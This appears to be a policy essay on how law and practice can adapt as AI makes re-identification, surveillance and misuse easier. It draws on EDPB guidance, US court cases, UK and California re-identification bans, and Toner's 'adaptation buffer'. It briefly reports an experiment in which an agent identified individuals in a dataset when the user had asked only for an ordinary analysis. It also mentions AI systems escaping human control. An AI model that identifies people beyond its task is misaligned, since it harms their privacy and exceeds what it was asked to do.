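If a company runs a model on its own servers and later finds that it is more dangerous than expected, the company can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of these measures affects copies of the weights that people have downloaded. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. A developer should therefore want a much larger safety margin before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a service.

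Data holders can keep similar control by letting approved researchers work on a dataset without taking copies. Under the EDPB's guidance, if the security is good enough, only authorised users have access by means reasonably likely to be used. In the guidance's running example, the research institute uses technical measures to stop staff from copying the table of diagnoses. If the institute reviewed the table each year and could withdraw access immediately, the margin would mainly have to cover one year, so a factor of two might be enough instead of 32.

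That saving disappears if the table leaks, and the institute assumes that it eventually might. The EDPB therefore says that limits on access alone are not enough to make data anonymous. The holder must also control which tools researchers bring, because an agent with web access could link the records from inside the secure system. Controlled access also hinders research, because fewer people can use the data, approval takes time, and outsiders find it harder to check the results.

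### How American courts have adjusted

U.S. courts have spent decades deciding what to do when a search that used to be difficult becomes easy. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court considered journalists' request for the FBI's summary of any criminal record of Charles Medico, an officer of a company with defence contracts. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in the summary because the arrests and convictions it would list were already public.

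The Court disagreed. Without the FBI's help, somebody who wanted the same facts would have had to search courthouses, county archives and police stations around the country. That effort gave the records what the government called "practical obscurity", which a single computerised file would remove. The Court added that a computer can keep information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80.

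The Court made a rule for the whole category instead of estimating how long a search for Medico's record would take, so the FBI may withhold such summaries about private citizens without weighing each request. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update OIP Guidance Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee*, the Court held that the privacy interest in keeping them obscure "will always be high". A rule for a category doesn't change every time searching gets easier, but this one limits only what the federal government releases. If local courts put their files online, an AI agent could compile much the same summary without asking the FBI.

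The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal agents had carried out a search when they pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home from a parked car. The imager showed that the garage roof was unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Court reasoned that the agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn something about the inside of a home that they could previously have learned only by going in.

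Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that this protection would fade as soon as the device became common, even though the threat to privacy would then be greater. Makers had already produced about a thousand of the imagers, and anyone could rent one by telephone. The majority thought it clear that thermal imaging was not yet routine and declined to reconsider whether protection should depend on that.

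Stevens was right that the phrase "general public use" in *Kyllo* is flawed, because the spread of a surveillance tool could take protection away. EU data protection law has the opposite effect, since the spread of a re-identification tool brings more data within the law's protection. If courts applied the *Kyllo* phrase literally, the law would be unlikely to protect people against surveillance with an AI system that anyone can use.

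Kerr (2011) argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that courts try to restore the earlier balance when technology changes it. They tighten the rules when technology gives the police much more power, as in *Kyllo*, and loosen them when it helps criminals. For example, cars let bootleggers in the 1920s move alcohol quickly and out of sight, so courts let police search cars without a warrant. Later, the Supreme Court let police follow a car on public roads with a hidden radio beeper but required a warrant to track the beeper inside a home, which left the police with roughly the powers they had without the device.

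After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones that had been within 150 metres of the bank. Google supplied data on 19 users without their names, then identified three whom police had selected. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining such records is a search, even if they cover only a short time. The majority relied on earlier reasoning that following somebody for a long period used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that nobody was doing it. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

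The earlier cost had clearly limited how often police did this. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. A design change may have restored more privacy than the judgment did. In July 2025 Google moved the location records from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

Slobogin, another law professor, argues in *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011) that most of Kerr's examples don't strongly support his theory, and that the theory is a form of originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. In a later book, Kerr finds the approach among justices with opposed philosophies, according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*. This is evidence of the theory's appeal, but it doesn't fully answer Slobogin's objection.

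*Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2020) raises the more basic problem that the theory doesn't require the earlier balance to have been a good one. Before AI made it easier to identify people on internet forums, the difficulty of doing so protected both whistleblowers and harassers, but nobody had chosen that level of protection. A lawmaker who wants to restore it should be able to explain why it was right.

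Deciding when to make a rule is also difficult. Kerr thinks courts must either wait until a technology has stabilised or make rules that last for a limited time, and generally prefers waiting because early rulings are often wrong. With AI the wait could be very long, and people would meanwhile keep publishing data that nobody can withdraw, so rules that expire look more suitable. Some experts who assess health data under HIPAA already issue certificates that expire, after which the holder needs a new assessment.

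### Forbidding the act

A warrant requirement limits what police may do with an ability they already have. Lawmakers can place a similar limit on everyone by banning re-identification itself. Section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. The offence applies whether the work took forty hours or one minute. The penalty is a fine, and there are defences for people who were preventing crime or acting in the public interest.

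Such a ban doesn't go out of date when matching gets easier, but AI can still make it unclear whether someone has broken it. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, an agent often named the person in a dataset when the user had asked only for an ordinary analysis. That user hasn't knowingly identified anybody. But a user who knew that agents tend to do this might be reckless, so the outcome could again depend on what people know about AI's abilities.

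California combines a ban with a test of ability. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, information is "deidentified" only if it cannot reasonably be used to infer information about a particular consumer or be linked to one. The business holding it must also:

- take reasonable measures to keep it from being associated with a person or household
- promise publicly not to try to re-identify it, except to test its own methods
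- require anyone who receives it, by contract, to follow the same rules

A business that keeps all its promises can still lose the exemption if AI means the data can reasonably be linked to people. The promises are useful because regulators and customers can enforce them before anyone has settled how easy re-identification has become.

Contracts alone are weaker. The EDPB wants contracts that support technical measures to be "reliable, verifiable and enforceable". Verification is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because a recipient can match records on its own computer without the supplier finding out. Contracts also don't bind anyone who steals the data.

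The British offence has the same problem with detection, and prosecutors appear to have made little use of it. Older bans on hacking provide some indirect evidence of how well such bans work. Unauthorised access to computers has been a crime in Britain since 1990, yet the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks this autumn. Nobody knows how many more there would have been without the law. A ban probably works best on companies with a reputation and assets to lose, such as insurers and advertisers, and it does much less to stop criminals abroad.

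A ban would most easily catch people who publish what they did, such as the researchers whose papers made the Netflix and Hacker News attacks public. If a ban discouraged this work, data holders would lose their best source of warnings, while criminals could continue in private. Reassessment would also suffer, because assessors need to know the state of the art in re-identification techniques. The EDPB encourages research on these techniques for that reason.

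British law has a separate defence for researchers who test de-identification. They must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, intend no damage or distress, and notify the regulator or the data's controller without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible. This is a sensible compromise, but researchers can rely on the defence only after being accused, so a cautious university might refuse to approve the project.

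In 2016, researchers at the University of Melbourne showed that they could decrypt doctors' identifiers in a health dataset that Australia's government had published. The government then proposed making such re-identification an offence, but the bill never passed. It would have discouraged the kind of research that had revealed the government's mistake, and it would not have removed the copies of the data already downloaded.

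### Time to adapt to dangerous models

The worst uses of AI models, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid, are already serious crimes in most countries. But a ban that deters nearly everyone isn't enough when one offender could kill thousands of people.

Some people therefore want to indefinitely keep dangerous models from anyone who would misuse them, by tracking advanced chips, protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that this would fail and threaten people's freedom. The cost of reproducing any given AI capability falls so quickly that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years.

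Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even real nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that they were even partly enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium.

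Toner's alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. Suppose the computing needed to train a model with that ability first costs $100 million, and a dangerous group can spend $1 million. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the low end of the estimates mentioned earlier, the group could train its own model after about 4.2 years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, the high end, the group could do so after little more than one year. The buffer ends immediately if somebody publishes or steals the weights of a suitable model.

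Governments and companies could use the buffer to build the best models into defensive software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and help critical infrastructure operators improve their security. Toner offers this list as a non-specialist's sketch rather than as firm recommendations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier called for more work of this kind to complement changes to what models can do. These measures raise the effort an attacker needs, c(t) in the effort test, after it has fallen, whereas reassessment only records the fall.

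A developer can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new model's weights private for months or years, and Toner supports a limited delay of this kind. Better forecasts also help because they let defenders start earlier. Toner judged from OpenAI's tests that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If it began by July 2025, when OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology, nearly a year and a half of it has passed.

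The buffer may be too short, since a hospital may need years to replace old equipment and a vaccine programme can take just as long. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make existing models much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. Several threats might arrive together. Toner doesn't expect the approach to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, a danger people have no comparable experience with.

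Defenders can also use only the part of the buffer they know about. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in March and tells nobody until it releases the model in September, hospitals and power companies lose six months of preparation. Promptly sharing test results with the people who have to prepare would burden a developer far less than delaying a release.
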